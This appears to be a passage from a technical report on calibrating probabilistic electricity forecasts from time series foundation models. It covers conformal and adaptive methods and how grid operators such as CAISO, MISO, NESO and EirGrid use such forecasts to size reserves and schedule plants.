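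Applying a recalibration curve beyond the levels used to fit it can make a forecast worse. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the November 2026 study, fitted isotonic curves for four models at levels from 10% to 90% and then applied them to the 99% quantile. The average coverage error at that quantile doubled from 5.3 to 10.6 percentage points, because the curve is flat beyond its last point and gives the 99% quantile the same label as the 90% quantile. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth formula with two parameters, reduced the error to 2.7 points. When the fit included the 99% level, isotonic recalibration had the lowest error, at 1.7 points. An operator should therefore include the level that sets the reserve when fitting the curve.

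### The limits of a single curve

The November 2026 study also proves that a single curve for all lead times can remove the pooled error completely, as long as pooled coverage rises without jumps. But it proves that no such curve can reduce the average error by lead time below half the difference between the original forecast's average error by lead time and its pooled error.

In the earlier example, coverage was 98% at six hours ahead and 82% at 30 hours ahead, each 8 points from the 90% target. Relabelling with a single curve moves the quantiles for all lead times in the same direction. Raising the level improves coverage at 30 hours but leaves coverage at six hours at least 8 points too high, while lowering it leaves coverage at 30 hours at least 8 points too low. Relabelling therefore can't reduce the average error across the two lead times below 4 points.

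With normal errors, the actual results are somewhat worse than this limit:

| Stated level used as the 90% quantile | Coverage, 6 hours ahead | Coverage, 30 hours ahead | Pooled error | Error by lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no correction) | 98% | 82% | 0 points | 8 points |
| 96.4% | 99.8% | 90% | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 78.8% | 90% | 72% | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |

The second row has the smallest possible error by lead time, but the operator would hold far too much reserve six hours ahead.

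Relabelling can also increase the conditional error, which is measured among forecasts with similar predicted values. The study constructs a case in which the model predicts the same median for two types of day, which is too high for one and too low for the other. Any curve that removes the pooled error gives the two types different medians and raises the conditional error by almost 50 points. Real forecasts rarely get this much worse, but the example shows that a perfect pooled result is not evidence that the forecast has improved on particular days.

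### How much relabelling helped foundation models

The study fitted isotonic curves on the earliest 20% of forecasts in each of 42 datasets and tested them on the rest. On average across 14 models, the pooled error fell 37%, the error by lead time 19% and the conditional error 15%.

Pooled error fell by 51 to 62% for the original Chronos, Sundial and TimesFM 2.5, by 40% for Chronos-2, and by 9 to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, which started with smaller errors. In one of the clearest successes, the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle rose from 77% to 91%.

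After correction, the error by lead time fell in only 62% of the model-dataset combinations. It rose from 10.5 to 11.7 points for the small Moirai model on hourly Seattle speeds, where the model's errors cancel over the day. An operator should therefore test a correction on later data before using it.

When the researchers drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%. Operators can't do this because it requires future outcomes. The difference suggests that calibration changes considerably over time, and that tests with random splits make recalibration look better than it would be in operation. The study gives no separate recalibration results for electricity.

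### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can move a quantile beyond the highest value on the model's list. Conformalized quantile regression, the version for quantile forecasts, starts from the model's own interval. α is the share of outcomes allowed to fall outside the interval.

1. For each of *m* past forecasts, calculate the score max(lower end − outcome, outcome − upper end). It is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside.
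2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick number *k*, where *k* is (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Subtract this score from the lower end of the next interval and add it to the upper end. A negative score makes the interval narrower.

The overconfident model above gives a 90% interval from 29,136 to 30,864 MW. With 99 past evenings, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 452 MW, the corrected interval runs from 28,684 to 31,316 MW, which is the correct 90% interval for this hour.

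The method guarantees that the new interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the model or the distribution of its errors. The proof assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the past scores and the new one is equally likely. With 99 past scores, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

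This probability is an average over possible calibration records. With 99 exchangeable scores, the true coverage of a corrected interval is typically between 87% and 93%. The guarantee also applies to both ends of the interval together, so an operator setting reserves should use the outcome minus the upper quantile as the score and correct only that quantile.

High quantiles require long records. For a 99.9% quantile, *k* exceeds *m* when there are fewer than 999 scores, and only an infinite margin then satisfies the guarantee. A 7 p.m. forecast yields one score a day, so collecting 999 takes nearly three years.

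The simplest form of conformal prediction adds the same margin to a point forecast every day. In the example with settled and unsettled days, this gives the single margin of 1,538 MW that costs 28% more than margins matched to the weather. The quantile version keeps the differences in interval width that the model has learned.

There is some evidence that these corrections have practical value in electricity markets. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for electricity price forecasting*, combined several conformal price forecasts. The combination gave narrow intervals with high coverage and increased a battery's simulated trading returns.

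### Why the guarantee fails on grid data

Load and weather errors aren't exchangeable, because errors in July differ from those in April, a large error one evening in a heatwave makes another more likely, and the grid itself changes.

In *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) applied the simple version to point forecasts of Texas demand one, three and seven days ahead. Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals covered 84 to 86% of outcomes with a year of history and 88 to 91% with only 93 days. Achour and colleagues blame the shortfalls on data that aren't exchangeable. Recent errors may be a better guide than a full year of them, but each setting had only 20 test periods, so a few unusual days could explain the difference. The method used the same margin for every lead time, so it shares the weakness of a single relabelling curve.

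Suppose a data centre that draws a steady 300 MW connects to the grid, and the forecast does not account for it. Errors still have a standard deviation of 800 MW, but they now average 300 MW instead of zero. The table shows the 95% margin 30 days after the connection for calibration records of different lengths, ignoring sampling noise.

| Calibration record | Margin | Chance of shortfall |
|---|---|---|
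| No update | 1,316 MW | 10.2% |
| Last 365 days | 1,348 MW | 9.5% |
| Last 60 days | 1,489 MW | 6.9% |
| Last 30 days | 1,616 MW | 5.0% |

The shortest record adapts fastest, but its margin is the largest of 30 errors, which typically varies by about 400 MW between records of that length. If the engineer knows when the data centre will connect, adding 300 MW to the forecast is better. A transformer that takes recent net load as input may also make part of this adjustment by itself.

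### Updating the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the level after every outcome. If α is the intended share of misses and *a* is the share currently used to calculate the margin, the update is

new a = a + γ·(α − miss),

where *miss* is 1 if the outcome exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. In the table, α is 5%, γ is 0.02, and the margins come from normal errors with a standard deviation of 800 MW.

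| Evening | Share *a* | Margin | Result | New *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1,316 MW | shortfall | 5.0 − 1.9 = 3.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1,493 MW | shortfall | 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1,806 MW | covered | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1,781 MW | covered | 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4% |

Each shortfall takes 19 covered evenings to reverse. A third shortfall in a row would have made *a* negative, and the method would then have required an infinite margin.

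This rule is attractive because its guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data. After *t* outcomes, the average share of misses differs from α by at most (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ)/(γt), where a₁ is the starting value. But this bound is loose for one forecast per day. With the values in the table, it is 13 percentage points after a year and takes more than 13 years to fall to one point.

A larger γ tightens the limit but can make the margins useless. With γ at 0.1, the limit after a year is 2.9 points, but a single shortfall changes *a* from 5% to −4.5%, and the margin is infinite for the next ten evenings. An infinite margin can't fall short, so these evenings raise the average coverage but give the operator no usable figure for how much reserve to hold.

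Forecasting a day ahead also delays the correction. In a three-day heatwave, forecasters issue the second evening's forecast before they observe the first evening's shortfall, so the margin widens only on the third evening.

Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, tested the rule on nine wind, solar and hydropower series, mostly hourly, using LSTM forecasts one step ahead. The original 90% intervals covered between 43% and 92% of outcomes, depending on the series, and the rule brought coverage to between 88% and 91% on all nine. For the solar plant with the worst original coverage, the intervals had to be 3.7 times as wide.

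Sanchela and Anand also simulated a series whose random variation suddenly increased. In the 180 steps after each increase, the adaptive intervals covered only 70 to 72% of outcomes. Their own version, which gives more weight to misses during periods of poor coverage, covered 86%, but its intervals were 26 to 38% wider. It also raised overall coverage to 92 to 94% on most of the real series, so some of its advantage comes from intervals that are too wide on ordinary days.

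In their main comparison, the standard adaptive intervals reached 90% coverage in 48 to 68% of 24-hour windows. This result is less poor than it looks, because even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals with independent misses would reach that coverage in only about 56% of windows. Three misses in 24 hours are enough to bring coverage below 90%.

Updating a single level every hour can hide a fault that recurs at the same time each day. Suppose new rooftop panels make midday net load harder to predict, and the margin falls short 24% of the time during the five midday hours but never at other times. The overall rate is 24% × 5/24 = 5%, which is on target, so the rule makes no lasting correction. Running a separate update for each clock hour would reveal the problem, but each would then receive only one outcome per day.

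### Separate corrections for groups

Mondrian conformal prediction divides past forecasts into groups and calculates a separate correction for each. For the model with 98% coverage six hours ahead and 82% coverage 30 hours ahead, suppose errors are normal, with standard deviations of 400 MW and 800 MW respectively. Grouping by horizon would lower the 90% quantile by 309 MW at six hours and raise it by 293 MW at 30 hours. Both quantiles would then have 90% coverage, which a single relabelling curve can't achieve.

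*A Grid-Aware Spatio-Temporal Framework for Probabilistic Load Forecasting with Mondrian Conformal Calibration* (2026) applied grouped conformal calibration to Brazil's power system. Its model uses a graph attention network to represent links between parts of the grid and an LSTM to predict the quantiles. The researchers kept the attention network's weights fixed and calibrated each combination of place and time separately. For forecasts 1, 6 and 24 hours ahead, coverage was close to 90%, and the intervals were considerably narrower than those of the comparison models. The study supports grouped calibration on a national grid, but its model is not a standard transformer.

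Dividing forecasts into groups quickly reduces the number of scores in each. Five regions, 24 clock hours and four seasons make 480 groups, each with about 91 forecasts per year for a given lead time. That is enough for a 97.5% quantile, which would depend on the second-largest score, but a 99% quantile needs at least 99 scores. A group for predicted weather fronts, with 30 days a year, would need more than a year of data even for the 97.5% quantile. Combining these days with ordinary days provides more scores, but the ordinary days then largely determine the margin for the fronts.

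Adding up the corrected intervals for separate places doesn't necessarily give a valid interval for their total, so *Hierarchical Probabilistic Conformal Prediction* (2024) proposes a method that gives valid intervals for both individual circuits and the substation that supplies them.

Grouped and adaptive corrections require careful records. The R package presented in *conformalForecast* (2026) stores errors by issue time and lead time and updates the calibration as outcomes arrive. The paper demonstrates this on the Australian market operator's price forecasts. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists newer methods that correct bias as it develops or cover several lead times jointly, but notes that researchers had tested them only on models other than foundation models.

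### Fine-tuning and retraining

None of the corrections described so far gives the model new information. A model that can't distinguish settled from unsettled days needs better inputs, further training or both.

There is much less evidence on how fine-tuning affects calibration than on how it affects accuracy. The mixed results for TimesFM in Texas and Chronos-2 in *FETS Benchmark* don't show whether coverage improved.

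In *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on a university building in Denmark and adapted it to a research building in Switzerland. Of the versions they fine-tuned, the one with the smallest error changed only the 455 weights of the output layer, out of 806,000. Its 95% intervals, calculated from 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, covered 93.2% of outcomes.

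Zaregarizi and Yavari provide weak evidence that fine-tuning helps, because they give no coverage figure for the model before fine-tuning. A forecast that repeated the previous day's values also had a smaller average error than the fine-tuned model, and the model received measured weather instead of weather forecasts.

Fine-tuning can harm calibration through overfitting. If errors have a standard deviation of 600 MW on the training data but 800 MW on new days, only about 89% of outcomes will fall below the model's 95% quantile. The engineer should therefore fine-tune first and then calibrate on later data that the model has not seen. Each retraining also requires a new correction, because the old one was fitted to the previous model's errors.

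Calibration data should have the same inputs as the forecasts used in operation. Al-Shareeda, Ozdemir and Jeon, in *Learning-based probabilistic load forecasting with post-hoc and in-model uncertainty*, warn that forecasts for buildings can become miscalibrated when software reconstructs missing inputs and the intervals don't include the resulting errors.

Training also leaves fewer records for calibration. In the Texas test by Achour and colleagues, the zero-shot models could use 8,248 of the year's 8,760 hours for calibration. An engineer who uses 80% of a year's data for fine-tuning has only 73 days left, and a conformal 97.5% margin for 7 p.m. then depends entirely on the worst 7 p.m. error in those days.

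## Setting reserves and schedules from the forecast

Operators can use a probability forecast in several ways, and each needs something different from it.

| Use | What the operator needs from the forecast |
|---|---|
| Awareness in the control room | the range of net load for each hour, compared with a normal day |
| Reserve sizing | a high and a low quantile of the net load error for each hour |
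| Choice of contingencies | the likely output of the largest plants and cables, whose failure would do the most harm |
| Hedging | the distribution of total energy over hours or days, to decide how much fuel or imported power to secure in advance |
| Optimization over scenarios | complete paths of net load, each with a probability |

Using the forecast for situational awareness requires the least precision. An engineer who sees that tonight's forecast range is twice as wide as usual may postpone maintenance on a power line without calculating anything. Most of the experience on real grids is with using forecasts to size reserves.

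### From a distribution to a reserve

An operator can size reserve from past forecast errors, from the day's own probability forecast, or from both. *Operating Dynamic Reserve Dimensioning Using Probabilistic Forecasts* (Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues, 2021) proposes methods of all three kinds and tests them on California data. Methods based on past errors work well when the errors recur, as they do in the morning and evening ramps, but poorly in weather that is missing from the record. Methods that use only the day's forecast can allow for an unusual day but miss recurring errors that the forecast leaves out. The combined method is meant to handle both unusual days and recurring errors.

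A later study from the same group, Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, sets out a procedure that accepts either kind of input:

1. Build separate error distributions for demand, wind and solar, either from the most similar past forecasts or from tomorrow's probability forecasts.
2. Combine them into a distribution of net load error by convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give the same total.
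3. Use the upper quantile as the upward reserve. The lower quantile gives the downward reserve, which is room to reduce output if net load falls below the forecast.

Suppose demand is equally likely to match its forecast or exceed it by 500 MW, and wind output is equally likely to match its forecast or fall 500 MW short. Convolving the two error distributions gives a 25% chance of no net load error, a 50% chance of a 500 MW error and a 25% chance of a 1,000 MW error.

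Those probabilities are correct only if the errors are independent. In the New York data used for the 2026 study, no correlation between the errors exceeded 0.09 in absolute value. But the data are synthetic, so they may not include the correlation that a real heatwave creates between demand and wind errors.

A quantile limits how often reserve runs out but not how large the shortfall is. The 2026 study therefore adds a second measure,

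Δ = (CVaR − r)·(1 − a),

where *r* is the reserve, *a* is its quantile level, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of the errors that exceed *r*. Δ is the same quantity as E[max(e − r, 0)] in the cost rule, the average shortfall over all hours, including those without one. The table compares two error distributions with a standard deviation of 800 MW.

| | Normal errors | Student-t errors, 4 degrees of freedom |
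|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile, held as reserve | 1,316 MW | 1,206 MW |
| Chance of shortfall | 5% | 5% |
| Average shortfall when one occurs | 334 MW | 606 MW |
| Average over all hours (Δ) | 17 MW | 30 MW |

The operator needs less reserve at the 95% level when errors are heavier-tailed, but the shortfalls are almost twice as large. The operator would need about 1,590 MW of reserve to bring Δ down to 17 MW.

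In the New York test, the procedure met its 90% coverage target in most zones with less reserve than a fixed amount would have needed. Assuming normally distributed errors gave too low a Δ in most zones. The researchers split the days at random into training and test sets, which tends to make results look better than they would be in operation.

They also compared probability forecasts with past errors as inputs for 14 July, the day with the most uncertain forecast. With probability forecasts, the procedure produced a lower upward reserve and, after the first eight hours, a higher downward reserve. But they calculated the risks assuming the probability forecast was correct, so the comparison can't show that the reserves based on it were better. The procedure could use quantiles from a transformer, though the study doesn't test one.

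### California's two-stage regression

Since February 2023, CAISO has used current forecasts of demand, wind and solar output to set the requirement for its flexible ramping product, a real-time reserve that covers uncertainty over the next five or 15 minutes. It calculates the requirement with the mosaic method described earlier, which involves no transformer and has two stages:

1. Three quantile regressions relate past errors in demand, wind and solar to the forecasts at the time. Each fits a curve aX² + bX + c, where *X* is the forecast, using 180 days of data for the same clock hour and type of day. The results shift the historical net load quantile to give a single number, the mosaic variable.
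2. Another quantile regression relates past net load errors to past values of the mosaic variable. If it gives a line with an intercept of 1,100 MW and a slope of 0.5, a mosaic variable of 2,600 MW today gives a requirement of 2,400 MW.

Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, rebuilt the method for CAISO's market monitoring department and compared it with a plain historical quantile. The review uses four checks:

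- **Coverage:** the share of errors that stay within the requirement.
- **Requirement:** the average amount of reserve.
- **Closeness:** the average distance between the requirement and the actual error.
- **Exceedance:** the average distance when the error exceeds the requirement.

The table gives the results for upward reserve in the 15-minute market between 4 and 9 p.m., from February to September 2023.

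| | Historical quantile | Mosaic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96% | 95% | −1 point |
| Requirement | 1,801 MW | 1,765 MW | −2% |
| Closeness | 1,632 MW | 1,604 MW | −2% |
| Exceedance | 375 MW | 424 MW | +13% |

The mosaic method cut the requirement by 2%, but the average shortfall grew by 13%. Coverage also fell, so shortfalls became more frequent. Multiplying their frequency by their average size gives an average shortfall over all intervals of about 21 MW with the mosaic method and 15 MW with the historical quantile.

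The mosaic method therefore saved 36 MW of reserve but added about 6 MW of shortfall. This is worthwhile only if a shortfall costs less than about six times as much as reserve. CAISO aimed for the 97.5% quantile, which makes sense if a shortfall costs 40 times as much as reserve. The coverage figures are rounded, but even the rounding most favourable to the mosaic method raises the break-even ratio only to about 16. By CAISO's standard, the simpler method was better in the evening.

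Over the whole day, the mosaic method cut the requirement by 9% and increased the average shortfall by only 3%. At a ratio of 40, the two methods perform about equally, and rounding could put either one ahead.

Jeong found that only 35% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from zero, so the forecasts contained little information about the size of the errors. The extreme quantiles also depended on only about 13 observations for weekdays and five for weekends. Without CAISO's caps, the results ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. CAISO had chosen this model after comparing several with data that measured the errors against the wrong time interval. Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to the historical quantile until it had a better model.

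A transformer trained only on the same 180 days would have just as few extreme observations. It could learn from more inputs and from all hours together, which might help, but it would need to pass the same four checks.

### The dispute over the percentile

On 1 May 2026 CAISO launched the imbalance reserve alongside the Extended Day-Ahead Market, which it shares with two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp. CAISO buys the reserve a day ahead to cover the gap between the day-ahead schedule and real-time net load. The reserve requirement is a quantile of net load error, so CAISO had to choose which quantile to use.

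The original plan used the 97.5% quantile for upward reserve and the 2.5% quantile for downward reserve. In March 2026, CAISO proposed starting with 90% and 10% instead. In *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026), CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring supports the reduction and asks CAISO to consider an even lower level. In the same set of comments, California's Public Advocates Office, which represents electricity customers, asked for 75% and 25%.

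The advocates estimated each level's annual cost by reading prices and quantities off CAISO's charts for a simulation of 12 March 2026 and multiplying the day's cost by 365, so the figures are rough. The last column gives the holding cost, h, at which each level would be cheapest. The cheapest level is 1 − h/v, where v is the cost of a shortfall, so h = (1 − level) × v. The column sets v at $247 per MWh, the minimum CAISO assumes.

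| Upward and downward level | Advocates' cost per year | Holding cost at which the upward level is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% and 2.5% | $160 million | $6 per MWh |
| 90% and 10% | $66 million | $25 per MWh |
| 75% and 25% | $17 million | $62 per MWh |

The advocates' daily figures imply that raising upward reserve alone from the 90% to the 97.5% quantile would cost about $63 million more a year. If the quantiles are calibrated, this would avoid about 657 hours of shortfall a year, at roughly $96,000 per hour avoided.

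The dispute is mainly about what a shortfall costs. CAISO's estimate of $247 is based on the assumption that when imbalance reserve runs out, the operator must use the reserve it keeps for plant failures. The monitoring department considers this unlikely, because the real-time market has other resources that can cover the gap. If it is right, a shortfall costs less than CAISO estimates, and the cheapest level of reserve is also lower.

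Staff of the state's utility regulator add that most Californian plants already have contracts that oblige them to offer their output in the real-time market, so customers could pay twice for the same capacity. Their comments are in California Energy Storage Alliance's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026), along with a table of the uncertainty levels that CAISO's operators chose in 2024 when they raised the demand forecast by hand after the day-ahead market closed:

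| Level chosen by operators | Share of hours in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 3% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 50% | 20% |
| No adjustment | 48% |

The table shows that operators rarely thought they needed a 97.5% margin. It is weaker evidence about the right level for the new reserve, because operators could save a high level for the few days that seemed risky, while a fixed percentile applies every day. The advocates want CAISO to vary the level from day to day within the first year. Even at a fixed percentile, a calibrated forecast would increase the reserve on risky days, so the case for also varying the percentile is strongest if the cost of a shortfall varies or the forecast misses some of the risk.

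The storage alliance did not oppose the launch settings but warned that they could make the reserve unreliable. CAISO lowered the percentile and relaxed two settings that affect whether reserve can be delivered, including one for the energy stored in batteries. The alliance predicted that operators would not trust the reserve and would keep raising the forecast by hand. The alliance preferred to control costs through the demand curve, which limits how much CAISO buys when reserve costs more than it is worth.

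The monitoring department also points out that areas outside California may need a higher percentile, because some lack California's capacity contracts. It suggests that CAISO allow different percentiles in different areas.

### Results after the launch

In its comments of 30 April, the day before the launch, the monitoring department described 90% as the level CAISO had selected. The reserve then cost less than the critics had feared.

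| Period and area | Upward reserve | Downward reserve |
|---|---|---|
| May, California | $1.79 million | $1.25 million |
| June, California | about $1.7 million | $0.36 million |
| May to July, all three areas | $7.9 million | $2.7 million |

The May figures come from CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May report* (2026), the June figures from CAISO's *Monthly EDAM Performance Report* (2026), and the three-month totals from Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026). All may change as CAISO corrects its accounts. At the rate of May and June, California's costs would come to about $31 million a year, less than half of the advocates' $66 million, but two months are a poor guide to a whole year.

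Upward reserve cost an average of $1.40 per MWh in May. If a shortfall cost $247 per MWh and the chance of one was 10%, one more MW of reserve would have cost $1.40 and saved an average of $24.70. At that shortfall cost, the cheapest level would be about 99.4%. The 90% level is cheapest only if a shortfall costs about $14 per MWh.

That is possible if the monitoring department is right about the other resources. Extra reserve is cheap, but its low price suggests that flexible capacity was plentiful, so a shortfall may have cost little. The price would also rise if CAISO bought much more reserve.

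The storage alliance's prediction has not come true so far. According to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026), operators raised the forecast by hand in 139 hours of July, compared with 452 in July 2025. Hildebrandt puts the average adjustment at 125 MW, down from 835 MW. CAISO credits the new reserve for part of this drop. But the regulator's staff had already noted few adjustments in the months before the launch, so other changes may have contributed.

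Sharing reserve with the PacifiCorp areas also reduced California's requirement. Errors in the three areas do not all peak together, so their combined upward requirement in July was on average 510 MW lower than the sum of their separate requirements. California's share of this reduction was 350 MW.

These costs and adjustments don't show how often net load exceeded the reserve. Checking the 90% level would require CAISO to publish coverage by hour, ideally with the size of the shortfalls.

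CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts with first Extended Day-Ahead Market* (2026) puts California's gross benefit from the new market at $5.96 million for May and June, close to the reserve's $5.1 million cost there. Subtracting that cost from the benefit would be misleading, because CAISO argues that the reserve replaces other costs, such as compensation to plants that operators start by hand.

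### Three other operators

MISO, Britain's NESO and Ireland's EirGrid have each used machine learning to help set reserves.

| Operator | What the model is for | Status | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | reserve for the next few hours and margin for the next day | in operation | machine learning that predicts risk levels |
| NESO | reserve for each period of the next day | completed innovation project | probabilistic machine learning |
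| EirGrid | forecast of the largest infeed | trial | transformer |

#### MISO

MISO has the most operating experience. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes a forecast of "net uncertainty", which combines errors in the net load forecast (demand, wind and solar) with plant outages, changes in imports and exports, and network limits.

MISO uses the forecast to set Short-Term Reserve, which covers needs from 30 minutes to three hours ahead. Wang's slides show that the model predicts whether risk is high, medium or low. According to Utility Analytics Institute's *September 17 Grid Analytics Community* (2025), the model also selects the reserve requirement for each hour of the next day and a daily threshold for committing more plants.

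Control-room staff can easily follow a result given as three risk levels, but they can't read a 97.5% quantile from it. The reserve changes at the boundary between levels, even for two days that barely differ, and may stay the same for quite different days within a level.

RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* reports that MISO wants to improve its risk predictor after six missed calls. Whether six is too many depends on how many risky days there were and how many misses MISO expected.

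MISO is extending the approach to reserves that act within minutes or seconds. Campbell, in *Operationalizing Uncertainty*, gives June 2026 as the expected date for regulation reserve, the fastest of these. MISO (2026) does not list the reserve against the loss of the largest plant among the products becoming dynamic.

#### Britain

NESO's predecessor worked with the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, from 2021 to 2024 on models that recommend reserve levels a day ahead. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* explains that engineers can change the accepted level of risk and see how this affects the reserve. Setting the risk level is the same choice of quantile that caused the dispute in California, but these engineers can make it for each situation.

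An early test reduced reserve by an average of 300 MW per period, according to National Grid ESO's *electricity margins*. The reduction saves money only if the risk of a shortfall stays acceptable.

Control-room staff insisted that NESO give a reason for every recommendation. The project used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. For a recommendation 400 MW above average, they might attribute 250 MW to the wind forecast and 150 MW to the time of day. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that engineers liked these explanations. It also says that feedback was hard to get because control-room staff work in shifts and are often too busy for meetings. The team solved this by working with a control engineer who had moved to an office job but still worked one shift a week.

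The project produced a dashboard for the control room, but NESO doesn't say in its description whether engineers now use it routinely. A follow-up project, NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)*, ran until January 2026 and aimed to predict how much reserve each part of the country needs. Such predictions would address the problem of reserve stuck behind congested lines.

#### Ireland

Ireland's trial is the only one of the three that clearly uses a transformer, and it forecasts the largest single infeed instead of net load. This is the plant or cable that supplies the most power at a given moment. If it fails, the grid loses that power at once, so the operator sizes fast reserves to cover it. In Ireland it is typically around 500 MW, and it often changes during the day.

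From May 2027, EirGrid and its counterpart in Northern Ireland plan to buy reserves in a day-ahead auction. At 9 a.m., before the electricity markets have determined which plants will run, they will need a forecast of the largest infeed. Moshari, Cloonan and colleagues trained a model to predict the output of large plants and the flows on interconnectors for 48 half-hours, described in *Day-Ahead Forecasting of Largest Single Infeed/Outfeed on the Irish Power Grid*. They call it generative AI, and it has a transformer-style design. Its inputs include forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, and the availability of large plants.

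| Forecast of the largest infeed | Average error | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 a.m. the day before | 44.5 MW | 9.8% |
| Existing schedule, 9 a.m. the day before | 89.7 MW | 19.9% |
| Existing schedule, updated 8 hours ahead | 39.3 MW | 8.7% |

The transformer's error was half that of the schedule available at the same time, and close to that of a schedule based on much more recent information. Moshari and colleagues estimate that reserve costs could fall by around 15% if operators used the model's 95% quantile to set reserves instead of buying a constant amount.

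That saving depends on the quantile being calibrated, but the paper doesn't report its coverage. Average error also treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, although only those that are too low leave the grid short of reserve. The test was also short and included no winter. It lasted five weeks according to the text, but ten according to the dates in the results table (6 June to 14 August 2024).

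The quantile of the largest infeed is harder to calculate because the largest infeed is a maximum. Suppose two plants have independent outputs, each with a 95% quantile of 500 MW. The chance that at least one exceeds 500 MW is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Using the larger of the two quantiles would therefore leave the operator short of reserve about twice as often as intended. Calculating the quantile correctly requires joint scenarios for all the large plants and cables.

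### Optimizing the schedule over scenarios

Reserve sizing turns the distribution into one number per hour before the scheduling software runs. Stochastic unit commitment gives the software the scenarios themselves. In the first stage, it chooses which slow plants to start. In the second, it calculates the cheapest response to each scenario, given those choices. The problem is to minimize

Σ_i c_i·u_i + Σ_s π_s·Q(u, s),

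where u_i is 1 if plant *i* starts and 0 otherwise, c_i is the cost of starting it, π_s is the probability of scenario *s*, and Q(u, s) is the cheapest cost of running the system in that scenario, including any shortfall. The choice *u* must be the same in all scenarios because the operator makes it before knowing which one will happen.

Suppose a weather front is equally likely to arrive on time or four hours late. Net load will be 29,000 MW in each of the four hours if the front is on time and 31,000 MW if it is late. The plants already scheduled can supply 30,000 MW. A battery can add 1,000 MW but stores only 1,000 MWh. The operator could also start a 1,000 MW gas plant for $40,000, plus $60 per MWh for fuel. Each MWh of shortfall costs $1,000.

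| | Front on time | Front late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the battery | $0 | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Start the gas plant | $40,000 | $220,000 | $130,000 |

If the front is late, the battery runs out after one hour and leaves a shortfall of 3,000 MWh. Starting the gas plant is far cheaper on average and worthwhile if the chance of a late front exceeds about 1.4%.

A schedule based on the mean forecast of 30,000 MW would not start the gas plant. Adding a reserve requirement of 1,000 MW in each hour might not help, because the battery could meet it in any single hour. The scenarios show that the battery can't do so for four hours in a row. Markets can reduce this problem by counting reserve awards against the battery's stored energy. One of the settings that CAISO relaxed is meant to do this.

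The method's weakness is that the schedule accounts only for the scenarios included in the optimization. With 20 random scenarios, there is an 82% chance that none falls in the worst 1% of outcomes. Adding scenarios reduces this risk but makes the problem much larger. Scheduling 1,000 plants hourly over 36 hours requires 36,000 output decisions for a single forecast and 7.2 million for 200 scenarios.

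### Limiting the chance of a shortfall

A chance constraint avoids putting a price on shortfalls. The operator minimizes the cost of the schedule on condition that

P(available capacity ≥ net load) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the accepted chance of a shortfall. For a single hour with a mean of 30,000 MW, a standard deviation of 800 MW and an ε of 5%, the available capacity must be at least the 95% quantile, 31,316 MW. If the capacity itself is certain, this is the same as planning to the mean forecast with 1,316 MW of reserve.

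The two methods differ when the operator limits the risk of a shortfall over a whole evening. If each of four hours has a 5% chance of shortfall, the chance of at least one shortfall is 5% if the hourly errors move together exactly and 19% if they are independent. The table shows how much reserve each hour needs to keep the whole evening's risk at 5%.

| Correlation between every pair of hours | Reserve in each hour |
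|---|---|
| Moving together exactly | 1,316 MW |
| 0.9 | about 1,540 MW |
| Independent | 1,787 MW |
| Unknown | 1,793 MW |

The last row divides the 5% equally among the four hours, which is safe whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, an operator with good scenarios could hold about 250 MW less in each hour. Separate quantiles from a transformer don't contain the information needed to make this reduction.

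A chance constraint doesn't measure the size of a shortfall, so a schedule short by 10 MW counts the same as one short by 3,000 MW. An operator can add a limit on Δ to prevent this. The tail of the forecast also has to be accurate, because a small error in a high quantile can change which plants start.

### Choosing the time resolution by cost

The length of the time steps also affects the cost of a schedule. For the earlier ramp of 250 MW every five minutes, the table shows how far net load rises above its average within one step, and the cost of covering that rise with reserve at $5 per MW for the hour.

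| Length of step | Highest five-minute value above the step's average | Cost for the hour | Steps in a 36-hour schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,375 MW | $6,875 | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 625 MW | $3,125 | 72 |
| 15 minutes | 250 MW | $1,250 | 144 |
| 5 minutes | 0 MW | $0 | 432 |

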